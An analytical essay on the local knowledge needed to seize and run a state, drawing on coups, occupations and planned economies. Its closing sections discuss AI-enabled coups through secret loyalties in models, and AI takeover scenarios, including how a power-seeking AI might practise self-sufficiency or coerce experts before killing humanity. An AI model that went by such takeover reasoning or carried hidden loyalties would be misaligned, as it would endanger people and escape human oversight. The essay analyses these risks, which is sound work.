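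By October, many soldiers in the city feared that the government would send them to the front. The Soviet's military committee put its own commissars in the regiments and announced that no order was valid without its signature. On October 23, the soldiers of the Peter and Paul Fortress, across the river from the government's seat in the Winter Palace, sided with the Soviet after Leon Trotsky spoke to them. Most of the garrison, which had well over 100,000 men, stayed in barracks. The prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, had told a colleague that he would almost welcome an uprising because he had more force than he needed to crush it, but he could find only several hundred Cossacks under General Krasnov. Luttwak writes that the railway workers' union then threatened a general strike unless Kerensky negotiated, and that a strike would have stranded the Cossacks.

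The Bolsheviks bungled much of the rest. The attack on the Winter Palace came many hours late, partly because nobody could find the red lantern needed for the gunners' signal. But the Bolsheviks knew how the regiments would behave, and hardly anyone was coming to save the government, so these mistakes did not matter much.

The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 had far better positions. They included the Soviet vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB. Together they had formal authority over almost every armed man in the country. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea on August 18, declared a state of emergency the next morning and sent tanks into Moscow.

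The plotters had expected Gorbachev to give in and approve the emergency, but he refused. They also left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, at liberty. He went to his parliament building, climbed on a tank and denounced them, and the state television news showed it that evening. The same day, the vice-president held a press conference at which his hands visibly shook. Commanders trying to work out who would win could see that the plotters did not control even state television. Some tank crews changed sides, and officers of the KGB's special forces balked at storming the parliament, where thousands of civilians had gathered. On August 21, the defence minister ordered the troops out.

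Singh argues that this coup failed because the plotters could not make their victory look inevitable. The crowd also mattered, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Officers may wait both because they expect the coup to fail and because they do not want to shoot civilians. Under either explanation, the plotters knew who was supposed to obey them but not who actually would. Powell and Thyne use the attempt as an example of a coup that deposed a leader for three days but did not succeed.

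The plotters of the Turkish coup attempt of July 15, 2016 had good sources, including, according to prosecutors, the personal aide of the chief of the general staff. They planned to start at three in the morning, but the afternoon before, an army major reported part of the plot to the intelligence service. The other plotters heard that something was wrong and started that evening instead, when the streets were full and people were watching television.

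The plotters took the chief of staff hostage, but he would not endorse the coup. The commander of the First Army, based in Istanbul, publicly opposed it. Soldiers arrived at President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's holiday hotel after he had left. The plotters made a presenter on the state channel read their statement, but private channels stayed on the air, and Erdoğan spoke on one of them by video call on a presenter's phone. He asked people to go into the streets, and many did. About 250 people died, not counting plotters, and the coup was over by the next day.

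The Turkish military later said that about 8,600 soldiers, or 1.5% of its strength, had taken part in the coup attempt. Luttwak's account of Portugal suggests that such a small share could be enough if it included the right soldiers. The Turkish plotters misjudged one major, several senior commanders and the president's movements. They also seized the state broadcaster, which no longer had a monopoly. Luttwak had warned in his preface a year earlier that taking "the radio station" gained plotters little, because even small countries now have a dozen stations.

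### What the winner inherits

Seizing a state requires narrow but exact local knowledge. Plotters can ignore almost everything about the country, including most of its army, but they need to be right about a few dozen people and about what a few thousand others will expect. This is much less than Hayek's planner would need, but mistakes matter more than in sabotage, where saboteurs can usually try again.

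The winner doesn't need to learn the rest, because he inherits officials who know it. The tax office has a list of who owes what. A district police chief knows which of his villages are quiet. If these officials keep working and take orders from the new ministers, the new government can use their local and tacit knowledge as the old one did.

But officials may not come to work. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank would not pay out money on his signature, and a general strike stopped the city. He gave up after four days. He had seized the buildings but could not use the knowledge of the people who worked in them. The Bolsheviks, who soon tried to manage the economy as well, took weeks to break a strike by ministry and bank officials. Luttwak thinks that plotters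 could seize power in Britain but not keep it for long, because the public and the bureaucracy would act to restore a legitimate government.

Whoever seizes a state therefore depends at first on other people's habit of obeying it. If the habit fails, he has to make them obey, which requires knowing who is disobeying.

### Punishing the right people

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, which punishes particular people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes people for living in a certain village or belonging to a certain group. A ruler who wants obedience should prefer the selective kind, but he usually can't tell a rebel's helper from anyone else, while the neighbours can. Kalyvas therefore treats selective violence as something armed men and civilian informers produce together.

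An invented village shows why the information matters so much. It has 1,000 people, 20 of whom help the rebels. If soldiers shoot 50 villagers at random, everyone has a 5% chance of dying, so nobody is safer for not helping. Now suppose an informer gives the soldiers 20 names, 15 of them correct, and they shoot only those people. A helper's chance of dying is 75%, while an innocent villager's is about 0.5%. The soldiers have killed 20 people instead of 50 and given the others a much stronger reason to obey. Schelling's condition for a successful threat, that the victim must believe compliance will save him, holds only in the second case.

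Random killing can even drive people to the other side, if the rebels protect them better than obedience does. Kalyvas found many examples in occupied Greece. German forces punished whole communities for guerrilla attacks, but the resistance kept growing. At Kalavryta in December 1943, the Germans shot about 500 men and boys after guerrillas killed some 80 German prisoners.

Informers take risks too, so Kalyvas predicts that selective violence will be most common where one side is dominant but its control is incomplete, and rare in villages the two sides contest evenly. A side with complete control has little need to kill, because few people defy it. Where the two sides are equally strong, each badly wants information but can't protect anyone who provides it, so people keep quiet.

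To test this, Kalyvas reconstructed the killings of 1943 and 1944 in 61 villages of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, from interviews, court files and local records. The results mostly fit the theory. There was little selective violence in the evenly contested villages, although one might expect the most killing there. He attributes several of the exceptions to old feuds or to neighbours who protected each other. He relied partly on memories half a century old to judge who had controlled each village, so those judgements are less certain than the data on deaths.

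Other wars give mixed evidence on whether indiscriminate violence backfires. Kalyvas, Matthew Kocher and Thomas Pepinsky found in a 2011 study that American bombing of South Vietnamese hamlets shifted control towards the communists. Jason Lyall (2009) found the reverse in Chechnya. He compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled, often more or less at random, with similar villages it had spared, and rebel attacks fell by about 24% more around the shelled villages than around the others. Kalyvas accepts that indiscriminate violence can work when the rebels are too weak to protect anyone. A very strong ruler may therefore need less knowledge, as long as no rival can protect the people.

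Kalyvas found that many people denounced neighbours over land, marriages and old insults, and the armed men often couldn't tell these denunciations from honest ones. Even a better intelligence service can't fully solve this problem. If half of the informer's 20 names in the invented village were his personal enemies, a helper's risk would drop to 50%, and the people in most danger after the helpers would be those who had quarrelled with him.

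In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and some 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and it knew a great deal about its opponents. Yet on October 9 that year, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and thousands of police and soldiers let them pass. Knowing who the opponents were did not help once so many had gathered and the police and soldiers were unsure what their superiors, or each other, would do. Singh's coordination game applies to rulers as well as plotters, and rulers face it every day.

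### AI-enabled coups

All these seizures of power relied on people who could have refused to help. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which argues that AI could make such people unnecessary. Davidson discussed the paper in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI.

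The paper is mainly about a small group of humans, such as the leaders of a government or an AI company, using AI to take power. It describes three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that later do important work throughout the state. Finally, a few people could get exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

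AI could replace several kinds of human help:

| Who could refuse | What AI might do instead | What the plotters would still have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Control drones and other robotic weapons | Where opposing forces are, and which could intervene |
| Officials | Run the administration | The records and routines of each office |
| Planners and engineers | Design the operation and its weapons | How the particular target works |
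| Police and informers | Watch communications and pick out opponents | Which of the people it picks out are really opponents |

The right-hand column suggests that AI would mainly remove the need for loyal people. A president with an army of obedient drones wouldn't need his colonels, so he wouldn't care which of them resented him. He would still have to know which bases could send aircraft against him and where his rivals were on the night he acted. The Turkish plotters failed to catch Erdoğan because they reached his hotel after he had left, and a drone arriving at the same time would also have missed him.

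AI would also make much of that knowledge easier to collect. Luttwak's plotters traced careers through official gazettes and old telephone directories. A program with access to personnel files could trace the career of every officer in a country in an afternoon, and private messages might reveal grievances that once only an officer's family knew about. AI systems already in use in a ministry would have its records and much of its routine. Officials then could not stop a coup by staying at home, as they did in Berlin in 1920, because they would have handed over what they knew years earlier as part of an ordinary office project.

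A secret loyalty would change the problem more deeply. A human army has many commanders, each with his own views, and a plotter has to learn about them one at a time. If the same AI model controlled every drone, they would all have the same loyalty, and whoever had planted it would know it from the start. The plotter would not need the 45 risky conversations or the bluff over the radio, since identical systems with the same instructions would not depend on guesses about what the others will do.

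Governments could respond by buying military AI from several suppliers and keeping the systems separate, much as nervous rulers have long divided their armies. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers audit models for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share access to the strongest systems among several parties.

AI surveillance would help a new regime less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a program watches a city of 10 million for 1,000 active opponents, and correctly classifies 99% of opponents and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 990 opponents and almost 100,000 innocent people, who would make up about 99% of those flagged. Arresting everyone flagged would be almost as indiscriminate as the random shootings in the invented village. AI investigators could check each case at little cost, perhaps better than a jealous neighbour would. But they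 would have little evidence about opponents who stopped using phones and spoke only to people they trusted, so the regime would need informers again.

In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post about the paper, a reader argued that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, those with aims of their own, to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize the state and could not easily use humans to control it while it did so. If the AI then handed power back to them, the reader added, that would be good evidence that its makers had aligned it successfully. This objection makes a coup less attractive to anyone who understands it, though it does not make one less likely to happen. The plotter still has to judge a subordinate's loyalty, and although he has only one to judge instead of 45, he has no family or school friends to ask about it.

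Others doubt that states will hand over so much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a broader essay on AI, that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that people can limit what it controls however capable it becomes. If so, soldiers and officials would keep their power to refuse for a good while. Timothy Lee's objection about the secret robot army also applies to plotters who want to build their own force, because workers would notice what they were making. It applies much less to a head of government who orders the robots openly and pays for them from the defence budget.

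An AI that wanted power for itself would gain the same advantages as human plotters, and it could be sure of its own loyalty. It would still have to deal with every human force that could intervene. If soldiers and officials do most of the state's work when the AI acts, it has to learn whom they would follow, as a colonel planning a coup would. If AI systems already do most of that work, people will have gradually handed over much of the control the AI would otherwise have to seize, through one contract after another.

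## Ruling over an economy and managing one

Someone who controls a state still has to get food, weapons and money from the people in it. He can take a share of what they produce and leave them to organise their own work, as a racketeer does with a bakery, or he can organise the work himself, as the bakery's owner does. Regimes have tried both on whole countries, so there is some evidence about how much local knowledge each one requires.

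### Why a bandit settles down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, but he also used his army against bandits and defeated the sizeable force of a robber called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon moved on.

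Olson explained this by how much each kind of bandit leaves his victims. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A stationary bandit, who stays and keeps other thieves out, can collect a regular tax. His subjects keep the rest, so they have a reason to work, and he gets more than he could by plundering.

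Suppose the peasants in a valley grow 100 sacks of grain a year when they expect to keep it all, and one sack fewer for every percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Bandit's take | Left for the peasants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A roving bandit who surprises the valley gets 100 sacks once. If he settles down and takes half of each harvest, he gets 25 sacks a year, so he matches the 100 sacks after four years and comes out ahead from then on. If he expects a rival to drive him out within three years, he gets more by taking everything now. Olson argued that, for the same reason, a dictator who expects to fall soon will confiscate any asset worth more than the taxes he could collect on it before then.

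The settled bandit needs little local knowledge. He has to see roughly how much the peasants harvest, so that they cannot hide it, but he doesn't have to know which fields flood or when to sow. He can find a good tax rate by raising it until his take stops growing. In real valleys the weather also changes the harvest, so this could take him years, but he loses little by getting the rate wrong. If he sets it at 40% or 60% instead of 50%, he loses only one sack in 25. The difference matters much more to the peasants, who keep 36 sacks at 40% and 16 at 60%.

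Olson's bandit also has a reason to provide some public services. If he takes half of any increase in the harvest, he profits from building any bridge that adds more than twice its cost to the harvest. He needs some local knowledge to choose the site, though he can ask the carters. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

Ruling a population is not always profitable. Olson noted that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate each other, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. Cheap surveillance would make guarding less expensive.

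### What Germany took from France

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate. He examined Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Many scholars had doubted that conquering an industrial country could be profitable because, while peasants' grain is easy to tax, a modern factory depends on people with rare skills, who can work slowly or badly without their superiors being able to prove it. Liberman concluded that development can even help invaders, because it gives them more ways to apply pressure and gives the occupied more to lose.

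German-occupied France is the best-documented case. Under the armistice of June 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) calculates that these payments equalled nearly 20% of French output in 1940, though the occupation covered only half of that year, about 37% in 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. They still came to 28% in 1944, when the Allies liberated most of the country. These shares are somewhat too high because the output figures miss much of the black market, but they also leave out what the Germans looted.

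Over the whole occupation, France paid Germany 111% of its 1939 output. After the First World War, the Allies imposed reparations on Germany equal to 83% of a year's German output, and Germany defaulted on them. Occhino and colleagues also cite an estimate that Germany's revenue from all the occupied countries equaled 40% of what it raised from its own taxpayers, and that France supplied 42% of the occupation revenue. France alone therefore added about 17% to German tax revenue.

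A willing participant in the war would have contributed more than a conquered country. Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of World War II* (2020) quotes an estimate that the major economies devoted 50–70% of their national income to the war. Liberman suggested, as a conservative rule, counting a conquered industrial country as half a committed ally. France was worth somewhat more than half an ally in 1941 and 1942.

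The Germans did not need to understand French public finance to collect this money. They named a sum, and the Bank of France credited it to a German account. The French government at Vichy had to decide how to raise it. It covered about 30% through taxes, 36% by borrowing and 34% by creating money, and used rationing and price controls to contain the inflation. The sum was a crude guess, and at first it was so large that the Germans could not spend it all. But someone managing the economy who misjudged a quantity that badly would have caused a shortage somewhere.

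The Germans used the money to buy goods from French firms. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944*, writes that they wanted to keep order with as few of their own personnel as possible and get as much as they could out of the economy. By the eve of the Allied landings in 1944, a third of French industrial production was for German purposes. French industry had received German orders worth about 10 billion Reichsmarks and had filled more than 60% of them, despite air raids, sabotage and fuel shortages.

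Firms worked for the Germans partly out of fear, since the Germans controlled raw materials and could requisition a firm's machines, deport its workers or close it. But Lemmes thinks force alone would have been neither sufficient nor efficient, because the Germans needed willing managers and technicians. Most firms were willing, because German orders paid well, came with scarce materials and helped protect skilled workers from being sent to Germany, and because many products had no other customer.

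Some people took advantage of how little the occupiers knew. The number of public works firms in France rose by almost 20% during the war, and some of the new ones had no machines or knowledge of building. These firms recruited labourers and rented them out to the German construction organisation, which overpaid for the labour but still got its bunkers built.

Output across French industry fell to its lowest level of the twentieth century, according to Lemmes. Occhino and colleagues cite Liberman's finding that the cause was a shortage of raw materials, not resistance. German policy was also self-defeating, because French workers sent to Germany could not fill orders in France. Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that Germany conscripted 649,000 French civilians for its own factories, which together with prisoners of war came to about a tenth of the French labour force. Olson's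 theory would predict such behaviour from a ruler who is losing a war and has no reason to care what France will produce in ten years.

Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov, whose book the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies* describes, found that western European economies kept functioning under occupation because Germany emphasised production there. *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?* (2008) reports that the first year and a half of the occupation was Dutch industry's best period in a decade. In Eastern Europe and the Balkans, the occupiers plundered instead, which led to partisan warfare and the collapse of normal society. The difference resembles that between stationary and roving bandits, though it does not come from economic policy alone, because Germany also intended to destroy much of the population in the east.

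The people who hold the knowledge can still refuse to use it for a conqueror. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr to collect coal that Germany owed. Miners and railwaymen stopped cooperating, and for months the occupiers got far less coal than Germany had been delivering. But the German government was paying the strikers with newly printed money, which ruined its currency, and in September it called off the resistance because it could no longer afford it. The mine owners then agreed to deliver coal, so the French got it without ever learning to run the mines as well as the Germans did.

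### War Communism

After seizing power in Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks tried to run most of the economy from the centre, not just take a share of what people produced. They did this between 1918 and 1921, under policies later called War Communism.

In June 1918 the Bolsheviks nationalised large-scale industry, and in November 1920 they extended this to any firm with more than five workers and an engine, or more than ten without one. A Supreme Council of the National Economy directed production through dozens of boards, each in charge of a branch of industry. The government banned private trade in grain and many other goods. From January 1919 it divided the grain it needed into quotas for provinces, districts and villages, and sent armed detachments to collect it. In return, peasants got money that would buy almost nothing. An industrial census in 1920 counted some 37,000 state enterprises,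 of which about 5,000 had a single worker.

According to Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR*, total industrial output in 1921 was 31% of its 1913 level, and the output of large-scale industry was 21%. People left the cities to look for food, and Petrograd's population fell from about 2.4 million in 1917 to about 700,000 in 1920. The 1921 harvest was less than half that of 1913, and about 5 million people died in the famine that followed, mostly along the Volga.

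In March 1921, with peasants in revolt and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base in mutiny, Lenin's government replaced grain requisitioning with a tax. Peasants knew in advance what they owed and could sell the rest. The government soon legalised private trade and leased many small firms to private operators, while keeping control of the banks, foreign trade and large industry. By about 1926, industrial output was back to its 1913 level.

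In Olson's terms, the Bolsheviks had been taxing peasants' surplus grain at 100% (the last row of the table) and then lowered the rate. They kept all their political power, but stopped managing agriculture and went back to ruling over it.

It is hard to tell how much of the collapse came from a lack of knowledge. Industrial output was already falling steeply in 1917, before the Bolsheviks ran the economy. During the civil war that followed, their enemies often held the Donets coalfield and the Baku oilfields, and the Allies blockaded Russian trade until 1920. A severe drought helped cause the famine. Peace and markets arrived at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the recovery after 1921.

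Ideology also mattered. The government issued its decree nationalising small workshops in the same month that the last large White army left Crimea, so it could hardly have needed the decree to win the civil war. Lenin admitted in October 1921 that his party had expected to organise production and distribution directly by state order, and that experience had proved it wrong.

The success of illegal traders is the best evidence that the food ministry lacked local knowledge. These "bagmen" carried flour into the cities by train, and by contemporary estimates they supplied about half of the bread that townspeople ate, or more. They faced the same war, blockade and broken railways as the ministry, which was also trying to arrest them. Each of them knew some village with grain to spare and some street where people wanted it. But they also traded useful goods such as salt, cloth and tools for the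 peasants' grain, so their success may have come from better incentives as much as from better knowledge.

### The rice plan in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist movement, went further. On April 17, 1975, its soldiers entered the capital, Phnom Penh, and ordered everyone to leave, including hospital patients. At least 2 million people, many of them refugees from the war, walked into the countryside. The new government abolished money, markets and private property. It put almost the whole population to work in rural cooperatives, where people later had to eat in communal kitchens.

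The Khmer Rouge's four-year plan, drafted in 1976, called for an average of three tons of rice per hectare, two to three times the usual Cambodian yield before the war. The leaders planned to achieve this through irrigation. Labourers dug canals and built dams by hand, often without trained engineers, and some of the canals and dams failed. In many places the cooperatives levelled the old fields, which farmers had shaped to suit the slope and the water, and replaced them with a grid of one-hectare squares.

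Every level of the administration had to deliver rice as if the plan were working. The plan promised each person 312 kilograms a year. Suppose (the other figures are invented) that a district of 2,500 people farms 1,000 hectares and harvests 1,200 tons, but its chief is afraid to admit it and reports the planned 3,000. The government takes a third of the reported harvest, or 1,000 tons. That leaves 200 tons, or 80 kilograms per person for the year, and people starve. If the government had known the true figure and still taken a third, it would have collected 400 tons, leaving 320 kilograms per person, slightly more than the plan promised.

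The people in the district knew how much rice there was. Those who admitted a shortfall risked being accused of sabotage, and the leaders blamed missed targets on traitors. The leaders purged whole regional administrations and sent many officials to the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh, where at least 12,000 people died. Hayek's planner lacks local knowledge because there is too much of it and it changes too fast. The Khmer Rouge made this problem worse by punishing people who passed on bad news.

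Between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died under the Khmer Rouge. Estimates of the share executed range from about a third to more than half, and most of the others died of hunger, disease and overwork. Some of the victims were officials whom the leaders blamed for missed rice targets, but many of the executions were unrelated to rice production. The regime killed officials and soldiers of the previous government and singled out the Vietnamese and the Cham, a Muslim minority.

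Ignorance did not cause all of the hunger. American bombing and five years of civil war had ruined much of Cambodia's farming, and by early 1975 Phnom Penh depended on rice from the United States. Any government would have faced a food crisis that year. But the Khmer Rouge refused nearly all foreign aid, and its cadres told people from the cities that keeping them alive was no gain and losing them no loss. A ruler with that attitude may let people starve even when he knows how little rice they have.

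The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for three years and eight months while its subjects starved, and it fell only when the Vietnamese army overthrew it in January 1979. So a government can manage an economy disastrously and go on ruling, at least until a stronger enemy attacks.

### Planned economies that grew

The Soviet Union went back to central planning in 1928, and this time its economy grew. Angus Maddison estimates that output per person rose by more than half between 1928 and 1940. Forced collectivisation also led to a famine in 1932 and 1933 that killed more than 5 million people. Maddison estimates that total output tripled between 1950 and 1973, though Japan and West Germany grew faster. Growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, but the earlier decades are still evidence against the view that a central authority cannot run an industrial economy.

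Soviet planners got by with less knowledge than Hayek's argument seems to require, partly because they could copy foreign designs. The steelworks at Magnitogorsk followed the design of an American plant in Gary, Indiana. Knowledge of how to build a steelworks is largely general rather than local, and planners in a country with few steelworks do not need fine judgement to see that it should build more. In the later Soviet decades, the state planning committee drew up balances for about 2,000 groups of products in an economy that made millions of different items, and left the rest to ministries and factories.

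Much of the remaining work happened outside the plan. Factory managers employed fixers who travelled the country trading favours for missing parts. Families grew food on private plots that took up about 3% of the farmland and produced about a quarter of farm output. In effect, the planners relied on people with local knowledge to make up for the plan's failures, often illegally.

Governments also planned the war economies of the 1940s with considerable success. In 1942, after losing much of its industrial territory, the Soviet Union built more than twice as many tanks as Germany. The United States built almost 300,000 military aircraft during the war. From 1943 its War Production Board managed production largely by rationing steel, copper and aluminium among the armed forces and other agencies, which passed their shares on to contractors. The contractors kept their own engineers and foremen.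 Occhino and colleagues note that the United States and Vichy France used many of the same controls on wages, prices and finance, but the American economy grew quickly while the French one shrank, so controls alone do not determine the result.

War makes planning easier because planners need to know less. They want huge quantities of a few known products, and the public puts up with shortages of nearly everything else. It doesn't matter much if a tank costs twice what it should, as long as it is delivered.

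The operator of the production line with 100 dials needs only 100 bits of information instead of 300 if four of the eight settings at each step will do. For the same reason, a ruler needs less knowledge if he accepts more waste or worse bread. He also needs less if he cares about only a few of the dials. The Khmer Rouge leaders accepted an appalling result, and it did not remove them from power. The Bolsheviks found in 1921 that they could not accept theirs, because the sailors and peasants rebelling against them had once been their supporters.

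### Whether AI lets a ruler manage

An AI in control of a country could tax its economy without managing it, as Olson's bandit does. It would need to manage the economy only if it wanted things that people would not produce for it, or if it did not trust them to keep producing. Whether AI could then do better than Soviet planners is disputed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI capable of all human cognitive work would weaken Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local and tacit knowledge into data that people can copy and send, and it lets a central office process far more of that data.

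Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. A manager who owns her café works harder at learning what the neighbourhood likes, because she could keep using that knowledge if she left the chain. Headquarters, however, can coordinate all the cafés. If nobody but the manager can hold her knowledge, the model favours letting her own the café, as Hayek would expect. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge too, central ownership is better whenever

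λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number that headquarters can coordinate. λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates her café with the others. α is the share of her effort's value that she could still get on her own. The formula assumes that all the managers are alike, and it gives a sufficient condition, so central ownership can be better even when the condition fails.

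With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can coordinate only two of them justifies central control only if λ, the gain from coordination, is above 6.2. If AI lets it coordinate all ten, a λ of 1.25 is enough. So a modest gain from coordination can justify central control once the centre can coordinate every unit.

As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, which used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But Walmart buys and sells in markets and can see what its suppliers and rivals charge. Its success shows that one firm can centralise a great deal of local knowledge when it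 has prices to guide it, but not that a planner could run a whole economy without them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that rare situations, communication delays, laws and people's wish to have humans in charge could keep some decisions local.

Once a company has recorded what a shopkeeper knows about her customers, she also can't withhold it from whoever takes over the company's computers.

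Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly by appealing to tacit knowledge. A bank manager may sense that something is wrong from a borrower's posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings. An AI could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody has to choose what to record, and that choice depends on the judgement the AI is supposed to replace. The essay concedes that people once said similar things about driving, and that cars now drive themselves. It answers that interpreting people is a different kind of task, but gives no test that would show how far AI can get with it.

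The essay's better argument is that some economic knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research indicated that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people found out that they wanted one. No planner could have collected that preference beforehand, because consumers did not have it yet. A planner could launch experimental products too, but it would have to leave people free to refuse them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise the related worry that people will invest less in learning when they no longer control how their knowledge is used.

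This argument applies to a planner who hopes to match a market economy over decades, but a ruler who wants electricity, steel and enough food to prevent a revolt doesn't need to discover new products like the Walkman. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay made a similar point in the comments. He wrote that perfect planning may be impossible, but governments with sensors and language models could plan far more than they do now and do a lot of damage by doing so.

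Simulations have not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) analyses a program that compares a central planner with two versions of a market in an artificial economy of 150 sectors and 140 firms. Despite the paper's title, the program does not include a network of regional planners, which Fernández Salguero recommends adding. It scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality and administrative cost, and lower scores are better. Over the first ten economies, the planner averaged 0.10, the basic market 0.31 and the improved market 0.27. The planner also won in all five further test economies and in 100 more that Fernández Salguero added, and a search for shocks that would make it lose found none.

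The author warns that this does not show planning to be superior, because the program favours the planner. It assigns firms to sectors at random, so in a typical run about 40% of sectors have no firm and no firm can enter them, while the planner supplies every sector. The program also gives the planner most of the knowledge that Hayek said no planner could have. The planner knows exactly how much of each input every industry needs and how much each industry can produce, and its estimates of demand are off by only about 3%. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

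The arithmetic of planning is easy. The program solved the basic planning equations for an economy of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. Cosmos Institute quotes the economist Oskar Lange, who predicted that a computer would need less than half a second to do the market's work. He was right about the equations, but the planner still has to find the numbers that go into them.

The program includes one test of whether people would report those numbers honestly. Producers who exaggerated their needs ended up worse off, because an auditor with a rough independent estimate caught 91% of them. The Khmer Rouge leaders had no such estimate. An AI could get one for rice by measuring the fields from satellites, but checking what a mechanic says about a machine that only he has repaired would be harder.

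## Whether an AI could keep itself running without people

The leaders of the Khmer Rouge could go on ruling while their rice plan failed because it was other people who starved. An AI that killed everyone would suffer from its own mistakes, since it would stop running if its power stations did. Someone who only wants to destroy a society can ignore how it works, but an AI that wants to outlive humanity has to manage an economy of its own. This is a serious objection to the idea that killing takes less knowledge than governing.

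### The argument that killing everyone is suicide

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made this objection in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI means transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

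AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict. With the steps written out, its argument is this:

1. AI systems run on electricity, and people operate the power stations and the grid.
2. Parts of that system keep breaking, and people make and fit the replacements.
3. The specialised chips that AI runs on, called GPUs, last about five to seven years, so an AI also needs a supply of new ones.
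4. Advanced chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few firms, scattered around the world, can do each step, and much of what they know is in their engineers' heads.
5. So if everyone in a world like today's died, the AI would lose its power and eventually its chips, unless it could do all of this work itself.
6. It cannot be confident of doing work that it has never tried.
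7. So an AI that wants to survive will not kill everyone until it has practised.

The 2016 essay *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots* assumed without argument that an AI would have to direct production to dominate people. That assumption is true in AI Impacts' scenario, because nobody else is left to do the work. The early failures of the bomb designers at Livermore make the claim about engineers' knowledge plausible too.

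AI Impacts considers four replies. One is that a very intelligent AI could work out how to do everything by itself. Perhaps it could, but until it had tested its whole supply chain, its survival would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help but wouldn't remove the risk, because hardly any of the people who have such hands can service the machines in a chip factory.

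The AI could also practise keeping itself running without people before it attacked. AI Impacts expects people to notice, because a chip factory or a power grid is much harder for an AI to hide than its intentions. This is a good point about an AI that practises in secret, but visibility offers less protection if chipmakers pay the AI to do the work, because people would then see the practice without finding it suspicious.

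The AI could also enslave the people who have the skills, or persuade them to work for it, until it has learned the skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small group, because the experts live all over the world. But most French firms worked for the German occupiers, which suggests that an AI would not have to win the experts over one by one. An AI that ruled people in this way would already have taken over, and its need for their skills would protect humanity from extinction only until it had learned them.

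Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that Yudkowsky's picture assumes an AI with long-term goals, and such an AI would have to survive to pursue them. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources. AI Impacts concedes, however, that some people kill others and then themselves.

### Becoming independent first

In Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the AI gains overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure" before it kills everyone. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would not find this difficult. AI Impacts quotes his line about sudden death but leaves out the earlier step of gaining independence. A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already have secured its independence.

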